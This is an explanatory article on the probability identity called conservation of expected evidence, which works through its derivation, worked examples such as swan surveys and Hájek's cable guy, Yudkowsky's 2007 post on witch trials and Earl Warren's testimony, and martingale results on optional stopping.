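# Conservation of Expected Evidence

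## The identity, its derivation and the balance between likely and unlikely updates

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability theory. Under this rule, a person who is about to make an observation and will revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule must expect, on average, to end up exactly as confident in a claim as they are now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, named the rule in a 2007 blog post of the same name, but the equation behind it is much older. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality, lists "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations" as other names for it.

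### Degrees of belief and averages

The rule treats belief as a matter of degree. Someone may be nearly certain of being alive but only fairly confident that tomorrow's talk will go well, and numbers between 0 and 1 can express these degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the axioms that such numbers should satisfy. No degree of belief is negative, the full set of possibilities gets 1, and the degree of belief that either of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the degrees of belief in each. Numbers that satisfy these axioms are probabilities, and P(H) is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis H.

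A reasoner can also ask how probable H would be on the supposition that some other proposition E is true. This is the conditional probability P(H|E), and whenever P(E) is above zero it equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). Nobody has to find out whether E is true in order to have a conditional probability. A Bayesian reasoner who then learns E, and nothing more, adopts P(H|E) as their new degree of belief in H. That step is conditioning. P(H) is the prior and P(H|E) the posterior. The likelihood, P(E|H), runs the other way: it is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

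P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The word "expected" causes the most trouble in the rule's name. In ordinary English, to expect something is to think it will probably happen. In probability theory, the expected value of a quantity is a weighted average, the sum of its possible values each multiplied by its probability. The expected roll of a fair die is 3.5, although no single roll can give that number. Similarly, the expected posterior is the average of the degrees of belief that the reasoner might hold after the observation, each weighted by the prior probability of the outcome that leads to it. This average may well be a degree of belief that the reasoner is certain not to hold afterwards.

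### From the sum and product rules to the identity

A reader named Barkley, arguing with Yudkowsky in the post's comments, gave a probability of 0.95 to the hypothesis that all swans are white. To add a specific observation to his example, suppose that ornithologists are about to survey a region where nobody has yet looked. If all swans are white, they will find no black ones. If the hypothesis is false, there are black swans somewhere, and the survey has a 0.4 chance of finding one.

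We can picture a thousand equally probable ways the world might be. In 950 of them, all swans are white and the ornithologists find no black swan. In the other 50, the hypothesis is false; the ornithologists find a black swan in 20 of these and miss it in 30. So the reasoner should give probability 0.02 to a black swan turning up and 0.98 to none turning up. If none does, 980 cases remain, and the hypothesis is true in 950 of them, so the posterior is 950/980, or about 0.969. If one does, the posterior is 0. The expected posterior is therefore 0.98 × 950/980 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.95, which equals the prior.

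Nothing in this depends on swans. Let E be any observation that may or may not occur. Either H is true and E occurs, or H is true and E does not occur, and these cases exclude each other, so by the sum rule

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The product rule, which is the definition of conditional probability with the division undone, turns each joint probability into a conditional probability times a weight:

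P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side of the equation is the prior, and the right side is the expected posterior, which is the sum of the two possible posteriors, each multiplied by the probability of arriving at it. Textbooks call this equation the law of total probability.

The derivation changes very little when an observation has many possible outcomes. If exactly one of the outcomes E1, E2 and so on must occur, H splits into one piece for each outcome, and P(H) is the sum of the terms P(H|Ei) × P(Ei). Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) also derive the result from Bayes' theorem in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, which shows why the balance is exact. Each posterior equals P(H) × P(Ei|H) / P(Ei), so multiplying it by its weight P(Ei) cancels the denominator. The sum is then P(H) multiplied by the total of the likelihoods P(Ei|H), which is 1 because exactly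 one outcome must occur if H is true.

One example has three outcomes. An analyst does not know the chance of success in a repeated trial, and holds a prior that is symmetric around one half and favours values near it. For the next two trials, the analyst gives probability 0.3 to no successes, 0.4 to one and 0.3 to two. The hypothesis that the chance of success is above one half has a prior of 0.5. Its posterior is 0.1875 after no successes, 0.5 after one and 0.8125 after two. The average of these posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.5, the same as the prior. This holds for every other hypothesis about the chance of success, so the analyst's whole posterior distribution, averaged over the outcomes in the same way, equals the prior distribution.

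If the list of outcomes is infinite, adding up the pieces of H takes a stronger axiom, countable additivity, which is still disputed according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, objected to it with the example of a fair lottery that has infinitely many tickets. Each ticket must have probability 0, and the probability that some ticket wins is 1, but countable additivity would make that probability the sum of the zeros, which is 0. The ordinary axioms are enough for a survey with a finite number of possible results.

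Barkley raised a different objection. He argued that the equation relates probabilities held at a single moment, so it cannot constrain what anyone believes after learning of a black swan. He was right about the equation, since every term in it is a probability that the reasoner has before the survey. Yudkowsky answered that P(H|E), as held now, is the degree of belief one ought to have in H after seeing E. Conditioning thus turns a fact about present probabilities into a rule about future ones, and the algebra does not guarantee that the rule holds for a reasoner who will not condition.

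### Changes that cancel

The probabilities of E and not-E add up to 1, so P(H) can be multiplied by their sum without changing. Subtracting it from both sides of the identity then gives a form that one of the post's commenters proposed:

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)] × P(not-E) = 0

Each bracket is the change in belief that one result would bring. Weighted by their probabilities, the changes cancel.

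| Result of the survey | Probability | Posterior | Change | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black swan | 0.98 | 0.969 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Black swan | 0.02 | 0 | −0.950 | −0.019 |

(The two figures of 0.019 in the top row differ further along: the change is 0.0194, and its product with 0.98 is 0.0190.)

It follows that E and not-E cannot both raise the probability of H. If both had positive probability and both brackets were positive, the left side would be a sum of two positive numbers and could not be zero. For the same reason, they cannot both lower it. Either one result raises the probability of H and the other lowers it, or neither changes it. E raises the probability of H exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Coming home without a black swan has a likelihood of 1 if all swans are white and 0.6 if they are not, so it is weak evidence for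 the hypothesis.

The cancelling form also limits how much an expected result can raise belief in H. Belief cannot fall below zero, so not-E can lower it by at most P(H), and E can therefore raise it by at most P(H) × P(not-E) / P(E). With a prior of 0.95 and a result that is 98% probable, the maximum rise is 0.0194. The rise in the swan survey equals this maximum because a black swan would refute the hypothesis. If a black swan lowered belief in the hypothesis without refuting it, the rise would be smaller.

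Few real cases are as lopsided as this one, and Metodiev and colleagues work through a milder example. A researcher starts out undecided between two accounts of a process. In the first, the chance of success is exactly one half. In the second, it could be any value from 0 to 1, all equally probable. After five successes in five trials, the probability of the second account rises from 0.5 to 0.84. A sixth success now has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that figure by about 0.06. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24. The failure is therefore about a quarter as likely as the success but would cause a change about four times as large.

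A reasoner can sometimes predict the direction in which their beliefs will move, although people often shorten the rule to the claim that nobody can. In the swan example, the reasoner is 98% certain before the survey that their confidence will rise from 0.95 to about 0.969. They still cannot move to 0.969 in advance, because the 0.95 already includes the 2% chance of dropping to zero. The predicted change can also be downwards. The hypothesis that some swan is not white has a prior probability of 0.05, and the reasoner is 98% sure that this will soon fall to about 0.031.

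The LessWrong entry notes that the rule covers the size of an update as well as its direction. It ends by advising anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to do so now. This advice is sound only if "anticipate" refers to the average update. Read literally, it would have the reasoner raise their confidence in white swans before anyone has looked. When an observation has two possible results, the two directions are equally likely only if the possible changes are equal in size. Otherwise the smaller change is more probable, by exactly the ratio of the sizes. In the swan example, the rise is 49 times as probable as the fall and 1/49 the size.

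### Quantities that do not stay fixed on average

The identity applies to the probability of H, averaged over the possible results using the reasoner's own probabilities for them. If the average uses another measure of confidence, or someone else's probabilities for the results, it can differ from the value before the update.

A reasoner who expects no change, on average, in the probability of H can still expect its odds to change. The odds on H are P(H) / (1 − P(H)), so a probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the ornithologists find no black swan, which the reasoner gives a probability of 0.98, the odds rise to 31.67. If they find one, the odds drop to 0. The expected odds are therefore 0.98 × 31.67, or about 31, well above the current 19, even though the expected probability is still 0.95. This happens because odds rise more and more steeply as probability approaches 1.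 The small step from 0.95 to 0.969 adds 12.67 to the odds, while the much larger fall from 0.95 to 0 lowers them by only 19.

Posterior odds do average out to the prior odds if each result is weighted by its probability when H is false. In that case the ornithologists miss the black swans with probability 0.6, and 0.6 × 31.67 is 19. This follows from a theorem that Good (1965), in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credits to Alan Turing. The Bayes factor, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H), is the number by which an observation multiplies the odds on H, and the theorem states that its expected value is 1 when H is false. Multiplying each factor by P(E|not-H), the probability of that result if H is false, cancels the denominators. This leaves the likelihoods under H, which sum to 1 (provided that every result possible under H is also possible under its negation). Evidence therefore leaves the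 odds on a false hypothesis unchanged on average, though the individual factors can be spread unevenly around 1. In the swan survey the factor is 1.67 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Good also lists a more intuitive theorem of Turing's, that the expected logarithm of the factor is positive when H is true and negative when H is false, unless the experiment has no bearing on H.

The expected probability also changes when the weights depend on the truth. Here are the averages for the swan survey under three sets of weights.

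| Weights | No black swan | Black swan | Expected posterior | Expected odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoner's own | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.950 | 31.03 |
| If H is true | 1 | 0 | 0.969 | 31.67 |
| If H is false | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.582 | 19.00 |

The reasoner's confidence will rise if all swans are white, and will fall on average to 0.582 if they are not. More generally, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that the expected posterior of the true hypothesis, computed with the probabilities that hold if it is true, is at least as high as its prior. The two are equal only when the observation carries no information about the hypothesis.

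In their example, Alice gives probability 0.1 to a die being loaded so that a five comes up one time in five instead of one time in six. She throws it once. A five would raise her probability that the die is loaded to 2/17, about 0.118, and any other number would lower it to 8/83, about 0.096. If the die is in fact loaded, there is still an 80% chance that it shows another number and Alice moves away from the truth. Yet her expected posterior in that case is 0.2 × 0.118 + 0.8 × 0.096, or about 0.1006, slightly above her prior. As with the swans, the average change does not match the probable direction, but here the average is towards the truth.

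This follows from Bayes' theorem. If H is true, the probability of each result is the reasoner's own estimate multiplied by the ratio of posterior to prior. Results that favour H are therefore more probable than the reasoner estimated, and results that count against it are less probable, so the expected posterior is higher than the prior. The difference equals the variance of the posterior, as the reasoner calculates it beforehand, divided by the prior. For the swans that is 0.0184 / 0.95, or 0.0194, which is the whole of the rise from 0.95 to 0.969. Francetich and Kreps give a longer proof that uses the logarithm and also yields Turing's result about logarithms. They asked a substantial number of economists and statisticians whether they knew the proposition. None claimed to, though none were surprised by it, and the more ardent Bayesians complained that it was unnatural to state it.

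The complaint has a point. A reasoner who does not know whether H is true has to weight each of the truth-dependent averages by the probability that it is the right one. For the swans that gives 0.95 × 0.969 + 0.05 × 0.582, which is again 0.95. The reasoner may be confident that the survey will tend to raise the probability of whichever hypothesis is true, but this gives them no reason to raise their probability for white swans beforehand, since they do not know whether that hypothesis is the true one.

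Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, state both facts for observations that arrive one after another. Under the reasoner's own probabilities, the successive posteriors form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one. Under the probabilities that hold if the hypothesis is true, they form a submartingale, whose expected next value is at least the present one. When there are only two hypotheses, each new observation therefore, on average, lowers the probability of the false one or leaves it unchanged.

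With three or more hypotheses, that last consequence can fail. The reasoner might split the 0.05 probability that non-white swans exist equally between two possibilities. In one, black swans are common and the survey finds one with probability 0.79. In the other, they are scarce and the probability is 0.01. The overall probability of finding one if H is false is still 0.4, so the numbers in the tables don't change. But if black swans are scarce, the survey will almost certainly find none, and the expected posterior of "all swans are white" is 0.99 × 0.969, or about 0.960. This is higher than the prior of 0.95, so the survey will on average make the reasoner more confident in a false hypothesis, even though they have made no mistake.

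## Yudkowsky's 2007 post and its examples

Yudkowsky published *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson then wrote. LessWrong's later rereading thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the date as 13 August 2007. A day earlier he had posted *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), whose conclusion he presents as a special case of conservation of expected evidence. "Update Yourself Incrementally" followed on 14 August and "Hindsight bias" on 16 August. The posts belong to a long series that readers call the Sequences. The two posts on evidence are in Part C, "Noticing Confusion", of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book made from the series.

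### The claims and the credit for them

The post begins with accusers who treat every possible answer as proof of guilt. Yudkowsky writes that probability theory, and not just fairness, rules this out. He then derives the identity and sums it up in the slogan that every expectation of evidence comes with an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence. As the swan survey showed, only the probability-weighted changes in belief have to be equal.

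Yudkowsky also concludes that expecting to find evidence should not change anyone's beliefs before they find it. He adds that nobody can seek evidence to confirm a theory, only to test it, because no plan for gathering evidence can be expected to raise confidence in the theory.

Yudkowsky thinks this should come as a relief. A theorist need not plan how to turn every result to the theory's advantage, since an excuse that softens a failure also weakens a success. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a prior probability of 0.5, and an experiment will detect an effect with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. Detecting the effect would raise the theory's probability to 0.75, and failing to detect it would lower it to 0.125. The physicist then decides that the apparatus would often miss the effect even if the theory were true, and cuts the 0.9 to 0.6. Now a failure would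 lower the theory's probability only to 0.36, but a success would raise it only to 0.67. The rise and the fall, each multiplied by its probability of occurring, were both 0.15 before the excuse and are both 0.075 after it.

The mathematics was not new. When a commenter complained that a web search for the "law" found only the post itself, Yudkowsky replied that he had coined the phrase but was certainly not the first to point out the law. He mentioned Hanson's observation that a best estimate of anything should have no predictable trend. Luke Muehlhauser's *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012) matches the Sequences to the academic literature, because Muehlhauser worried that having so few citations would make some of them look more original than they are. For this post and its companion, he refers readers to any textbook on Bayesian probability theory, such as E. T. Jaynes's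 (2003).

### Absence of evidence

Yudkowsky argues that in probability theory, absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, contrary to the common saying. The identity implies that if seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it.

How far the probability of H falls when E fails to appear depends on how likely E was to appear if H were true. Suppose a geologist assigns a probability of 0.5 to an animal having once lived in a valley. If a dig had only a 1% chance of turning up a fossil if the animal did live there, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.4975. If the chance was 90%, finding nothing lowers it to about 0.09. Yudkowsky uses the first kind of case to answer people who emphasize gaps in the fossil record. Fossils rarely form, so a missing one is very weak evidence compared with the many that palaeontologists have found.

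The saying survives partly because of how people use the word "evidence". One commenter on the post pointed out that people ordinarily call a fact evidence only if it is strong enough to be worth mentioning, and a fact that lowers a probability from 0.5 to 0.4975 is not. Another commenter noted that planets around other stars are invisible to the naked eye, so looking up and seeing none is not evidence either way about whether they exist. This is consistent with the rule, which applies only when seeing E would have raised the probability of H.

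### The witch trials

Yudkowsky's first example of reasoning that breaks the rule comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in his *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. They treated fear in prison as proof, and also calm, since witches supposedly put on a bold front. If the accused fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had kept her from getting away. Someone following a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair, but Spee heard both because he was confessor to many of the accused.

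A commenter on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* identified the accusers' mistake well. They saw correctly that a witch might be calm, but did not ask whether a witch was more likely to be calm than an innocent woman. The probabilities that a witch stays calm and that she shows fear must add up to 1. If 80% of witches stay calm in prison, only 20% show fear. If 30% of innocent women stay calm, 70% show fear, so fear is three and a half times as common among the innocent as among witches. An accuser who counts calm as evidence of witchcraft, on the grounds that a witch would feign it, must therefore count fear as evidence of innocence.

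Some of Spee's pairs cover every possibility, since a prisoner either shows fear or does not, and either flees or stays. But a life can be neither evil nor conspicuously virtuous. Someone could coherently hold that both extremes are evidence of witchcraft, provided that an ordinary life is evidence against it. Another commenter compared this to bipolar disorder. Manic and depressive episodes are opposites, but each raises the probability of the disorder, and long stretches of ordinary mood lower it. The rule also applies to each person's beliefs separately. If one judge took fear as a sign of guilt and another took calm as one, each could have been consistent, although between them they would have condemned everyone.

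The post's example about God is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that if God's refusal to reveal himself, as a test of faith, is an argument for his existence, then the miracles in the Bible must be an argument against it. One reader objected that a God who tests people exists by definition, so the test cannot be evidence that he does. The same reader added that miracles are not the opposite of the test, since many believers regard them as part of it. A second reader repaired the example by treating the absence of a direct revelation as the evidence. Anyone who counts this absence in favour of God's existence must count a direct revelation against it, which is absurd enough to make the point. But most believers who speak of a test are probably claiming only that God's silence is compatible with his existence, which is consistent with the rule. The rule implies only that the silence is weaker evidence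 against God's existence the more one would have expected it from him, and that it is still some evidence against his existence if a revelation would have been evidence for it.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

The companion post's main example is Earl Warren's testimony in favour of removing Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast. Warren testified to a congressional committee in San Francisco on 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren* and the official transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, both identify him as the state's attorney general. According to the transcript, he brought up the lack of sabotage himself. Yudkowsky took the case from a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which mistakenly calls Warren the governor and has a questioner point out the lack of sabotage.

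Warren told the committee that many people inferred from the absence of sabotage that nobody had planned any. He called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that a fifth column (secret enemy supporters) had timed its sabotage as Japan had timed the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Yudkowsky replies that a fifth column might well hold back, but a quiet winter is even more probable if there is no fifth column, so the quiet makes a fifth column less probable. In the first version of the post, he wrote that the likelihood of quiet given a fifth column "cannot be as large" as the likelihood given none, and the later text of *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* has "won't be as large".

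Commenters objected within hours that this leaves out a possibility. There might be no saboteurs, or scattered ones acting on their own, or an organised group waiting for its moment. Scattered saboteurs would probably have done something by February, so the quiet counts against them and in favour of both the other hypotheses. We can put invented numbers on this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no sabotage | Posterior after no sabotage | Posterior after sabotage |
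|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Unorganised saboteurs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.176 | 1 |
| An organised group lying in wait | 0.2 | 1 | 0.235 | 0 |

The quiet, which has a prior probability of 0.85, lowers the probability that there are saboteurs from 0.5 to about 0.41, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it raises the probability that an organised group is waiting from 0.2 to about 0.235. The identity holds for both claims. Someone who takes the quiet as evidence of a waiting group only has to accept that sabotage would have been evidence against one, and in the table sabotage rules one out.

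So the verdict on Warren does not follow from the identity alone. It also needs a premise about likelihoods, and whether that premise is true depends on what "no Fifth Column" means. If it means no saboteurs of any kind, the probability of quiet is 1 without a fifth column and 0.7 with one, so Yudkowsky is right. If it means no organised group, there could still be scattered saboteurs. The probability of quiet is then about 0.81 without an organised group and 1 with one, so the quiet is evidence that such a group exists.

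One of the commenters who defended Warren's logic doubted that he would have applied it consistently. The commenter thought that if there had been a few small acts of sabotage, Warren and others in power probably wouldn't have taken them as evidence against a fifth column, and wished that someone at the hearing had asked what would count as evidence against one.

In the transcript, the chairman suggested that saboteurs would be foolish to reveal their plans before an attack. Warren agreed, and added that if there had been sporadic sabotage over the previous two months, the authorities would have been so alert that no "real fifth column activities" could succeed when the day came. This was partly a point about cause and effect, but it also implies that small attacks would have made him less afraid of a large one, so he did not treat both sabotage and its absence as evidence of the danger that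 mattered most to him.

This makes Warren consistent, but it gives his conclusion little support. Even if a waiting group is certain to stay quiet, the quiet can multiply the probability of such a group by at most 1 divided by the prior probability of quiet, which in the table is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. For the quiet to double that probability, Warren would have had to think beforehand that sabotage was at least as likely as not. But he thought the enemy would hold its sabotage back for a chosen date, so he should have expected a quiet winter, which makes it weak evidence.

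Most of his confidence must have come from somewhere else. He told the committee that the Axis powers used fifth columns against every country they fought and had "unquestionably" planned the same for California. He had been giving such warnings since before the United States entered the war, including one from the spring of 1941 quoted in a biographical piece on the history site Bunk. Someone with a prior like that gives almost no weight to the possibility that there are no saboteurs, and asks only whether they are organised. If we assume there are saboteurs, the table's figures for an organised group rise from 0.4 to 0.57. The absence of sabotage then looks ominous, but only because the prior already assumes that saboteurs exist.

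Another part of the testimony fits Yudkowsky's charge better. Warren had asked about forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversion or disloyalty. None had, and he found this "almost unbelievable", because Germans and Italians often came forward. He did not mention that people with nothing to report would also have stayed silent. He had just told the committee that no one could establish whether a person of Japanese descent was loyal. Taken literally, this means that nothing the authorities could observe would raise the probability that such a person was loyal. By the identity, nothing they observed could lower it either, so the lack of informants should not have counted as evidence.

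Readers still argue over the example. A July 2025 post that links to *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* is titled "against that one rationalist mashal about japanese fifth-columnists" (a mashal is a parable in Jewish tradition).

### Predictions with added details

A commenter called Stuart accepted the proof but doubted that it would matter much in practice. He wrote that global warming should make Europe warmer, unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, which should make Europe colder. It would be nonsense to count both warmer and colder weather as evidence of global warming, but it is reasonable to count warmer weather with the Gulf Stream in place and colder weather with it diverted. People who seem to be making the first claim often mean the second.

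Some made-up figures show that he was right. Suppose that global warming has a prior of 0.5 and that there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability with global warming | Probability without it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe gets warmer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Colder, Gulf Stream diverted | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Colder, Gulf Stream in place | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Someone who learns only that Europe has become colder should lower the probability of global warming from 0.5 to 0.375. If they then learn that the Gulf Stream has moved, they should raise it to 0.91. The expected posterior over the three outcomes is still 0.5, because cold weather with the Gulf Stream in place is strong evidence against global warming.

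Stuart saw that an inquisitor could use the same device, arguing that fear shows the accused is guilty and that calm does too, if it is of a suspicious kind. He thought this argument was flawed but not illogical. Yudkowsky answered that added details are clearly legitimate if they are observable and specified in advance. The Gulf Stream meets this standard, since oceanographers can measure where it flows. Suspicious calm would meet it only if the inquisitor could describe beforehand an innocent kind of calm that would count in favour of the accused.

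A detail noticed after the event can still be good evidence if it was more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, so the mathematics does not require anyone to announce predictions beforehand. But, as one of the post's readers remarked, it is easier to fool yourself if you have not worked out those probabilities in advance. A determined accuser can nearly always find some detail that fits afterwards, and will be tempted to overestimate how strongly guilt predicted it.

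### Silence and selected arguments

A source that can never report "no" can still provide evidence when it reports "yes", because silence from it is evidence for "no". People who have learned the rule sometimes miss this and treat the "yes" as worthless. A smoke alarm, for example, has no signal for "there is no fire", but its sound is still good evidence of a fire. Suppose the chance of a fire on some night is 1%, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a fire and 0.02 if there is not. The sound raises the probability of fire to about 0.32, and silence lowers it to about 0.0005. Weighted by the probabilities of sound and silence, these average to the original 0.01.

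A reasoner should describe an observation as what they actually saw or heard. "Nobody has reported sabotage" is a different observation from "there has been no sabotage", and it is weaker evidence against saboteurs if reports are slow or secret.

The same care helps with arguments from people who have chosen what to present. A barrister presents only points that favour the client, but a juror can still learn from them by comparing what the barrister found with what the juror expected a barrister to find. Suppose a barrister could find three good arguments with probability 0.9 if the client is innocent and 0.6 if the client is guilty. A juror who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the client is innocent should raise it to 0.6 on hearing three good arguments, a smaller rise than the same arguments would justify if they came from someone impartial. On hearing fewer than three, the juror should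 lower it to 0.2, even though every argument favoured the client.

How much the juror can learn this way depends on the gap between the 0.9 and the 0.6. If a skilled barrister can make any case sound equally good, there is no gap, and the speech should not change anyone's belief. A mathematical proof is at the other extreme. Even if its author searched only for proofs and never for counterexamples, a reader who has checked the proof can accept the theorem in full, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

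## Beliefs over many observations, and what a plan for gathering evidence can achieve

Yudkowsky's claim that no plan can be expected to raise confidence in a theory applies to a series of observations as well as a single one. People gathering evidence can choose each test based on the last result and stop whenever they like. The identity equates current confidence with expected confidence after one more observation, so someone might still hope to raise their expected confidence by choosing when to stop.

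### Learning as a fair game

Let Pn be the probability a reasoner gives to H after n observations. Hart and Rinott state that the sequence P0, P1, P2 and so on is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value.

To see why posteriors have this property, let X be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The average of X is then the probability of H, and Pn is the average of X given the first n observations. In probability theory, averaging a later average gives the earlier one, just as averaging the mean marks of several classes, each weighted by its size, gives the mean mark of the school. The reasoner does not yet know what Pn+1 will be, but it will be an average of X that uses one more observation. Averaging it over the possible results of that observation therefore gives back the average of X without it:

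E[Pn+1 | first n observations] = Pn

The same step can be repeated any number of times. Metodiev and colleagues point out that the expected posterior is the same whether the analyst looks ahead one observation or 100 billion.

"Martingale" was originally a gambler's word for doubling the stake after every loss. Paul Lévy published early results about the sequences now called martingales in 1937, and Jean Ville brought the name into probability theory in his 1939 Paris thesis. According to *Ville's Martingales (2 fragments)* (TSILB, 1998), Ville used the word both for a betting system and for a random process, such as the fortune of a gambler who follows that system. Joseph Doob developed the theory systematically in his 1953 book *Stochastic Processes*. In a 1971 article, "What is a martingale?", he described learning as a fair game between man and nature.

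### The cable guy

The philosopher Alan Hájek devised an example in 2005 that seems to break the rule. A cable guy will come to your house between 8 am and 4 pm, and every moment is equally likely. Your belief that he will come in the afternoon starts at 1/2. As you wait through the morning, less of the morning remains for him to arrive in, so this belief rises. If he arrives before noon, it drops to 0.

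| Time | Probability that he has not come yet | Belief in "afternoon" if he has not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 am | 7/8 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| 10 am | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 11 am | 5/8 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Noon | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The cases in which the cable guy has already come add nothing to the average, because belief in "afternoon" is then 0, so the last column gives the expected posterior at each time. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* (Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff, 2008) gives the general calculation. When a fraction r of the morning has passed, the probability that he has not come is 1 − r/2, and belief in "afternoon" if he has not come is 1/(2 − r). The product of these two numbers is 1/2 for every r.

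He cannot come at exactly 8 am, so some time must pass before he arrives, and during that time your belief in "afternoon" will be above 1/2. You are therefore certain beforehand that your confidence in "afternoon" will rise at some point. If you bet on the morning at even odds, you are equally certain that you will at some point wish you had bet on the afternoon. A commenter on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* offered this example as a counterexample to the sentence about clever strategies, while granting that it does not violate the equation.

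The sentence is about averages, so this case is not a counterexample. You are certain that your belief will rise at some point, but not that it will be higher at any particular time, since he may have come by then. Your belief is also not certain to reach any given level above 1/2. It reaches a level q with probability 1/(2q), which is 98% for a level of 0.51. Kierland and his co-authors argue that this is why you cannot adopt the higher belief in advance, since even a tiny increase might take your belief higher than the evidence ever would.

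They also show that being nearly certain you will regret a bet is little reason to reject it. Suppose the cable guy might come from 7:59 onwards. He is now slightly more likely to come in the morning than in the afternoon, so the morning is the better bet. Yet if you choose it, you will still regret it at some point unless he comes in that first minute.

The size of the regret matters as well as its probability. Suppose you have bet £10 on the morning at even odds. There is a 3/4 chance that he will not have come by 10 am, which would make your bet worth −£3.33, and a 1/4 chance that he will have, which would make it worth £10. The bet's expected value is therefore zero, as it was before 8 am.

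### Choosing when to stop

Suppose you decide to stop as soon as your belief in "afternoon" reaches 2/3, which will happen at 10 am if the cable guy has not come by then. This rule succeeds with probability 3/4. The rest of the time, he comes before 10 am and your belief falls to 0. Your expected belief on stopping is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0, which is 1/2 again.

The optional stopping theorem generalises this result to a reasoner who decides when to stop using only what they have seen so far. Suppose their belief stays fixed once they stop. At each later step, it either stays the same or changes by zero on average, so its average after any number of steps is still the prior. This holds even if the reasoner chooses each new test in the light of earlier results, because the identity applies to whichever test comes next. It also holds without a deadline, as long as the reasoner is certain to stop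 eventually. The probability that they are still going shrinks towards zero, and because belief always lies between 0 and 1, the contribution of those cases to the average does too.

That last condition rules out the gambler's martingale. A gambler bets £1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss, intending to stop at the first win. With enough money for ten tosses, the gambler wins £1 with probability 1023/1024 and loses £1,023 with probability 1/1024, so the average gain is zero. With unlimited credit and time, the gambler would be certain to finish £1 ahead. A reasoner cannot do the same with beliefs, because a probability cannot fall below zero.

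The theorem limits how often a reasoner can reach a chosen level of confidence. Suppose belief starts at p and the reasoner stops if it reaches a higher level q. The average belief on stopping is p, and the cases that reach q contribute at least q times the probability of reaching it. That probability is therefore at most p/q. Ville proved this result, the maximal inequality, in his thesis. A reasoner who gives a hypothesis 1% has at most a 2% chance of reaching 50%, however long they keep looking. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of a hypothesis has at most a 2% chance of ever falling to 50%.

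These are the reasoner's own probabilities, which allow for the hypothesis being true. If it is false, the limit is tighter. Posterior odds then average out to the prior odds, so the chance of going from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 50% (even odds) is at most 1 in 99. A researcher who keeps testing in the hope of becoming convinced of something false will therefore usually fail, provided they account for every result.

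Optional stopping and the maximal inequality support Yudkowsky's claim that a plan can include any choice of tests and any stopping rule without raising expected confidence. He limited the claim to a "fixed proposition", though, and some commenters looked for exceptions. One had a theory that they would post a comment, and confirmed it by posting. Posting made the theory true, so the proposition was not fixed in the relevant sense.

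Another commenter suggested choosing an action that is merely more common when the hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky replied that taking up gum cannot make you more likely to have a gene that protects against cancer, even if people who chew gum are more likely to carry it. A later commenter answered more generally that people are usually unsure what they will choose, so their own choices can be among the observations that the identity averages over. Someone who is 95% sure of choosing one way learns little from doing so but a lot from doing the opposite. Whether to choose an action because it would be good news is a separate dispute in decision theory.

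### How much a belief can move

A belief that does not drift on average can still move a good deal, but the amount of movement is also limited. In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt describe a forecaster who, every week, gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday when asked on Monday and a 20% chance when asked on Tuesday. These forecasts cannot both be well calibrated, because it would have to rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays. A forecaster who gives 50% on Monday, then moves to 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the others, could be well calibrated on both days.

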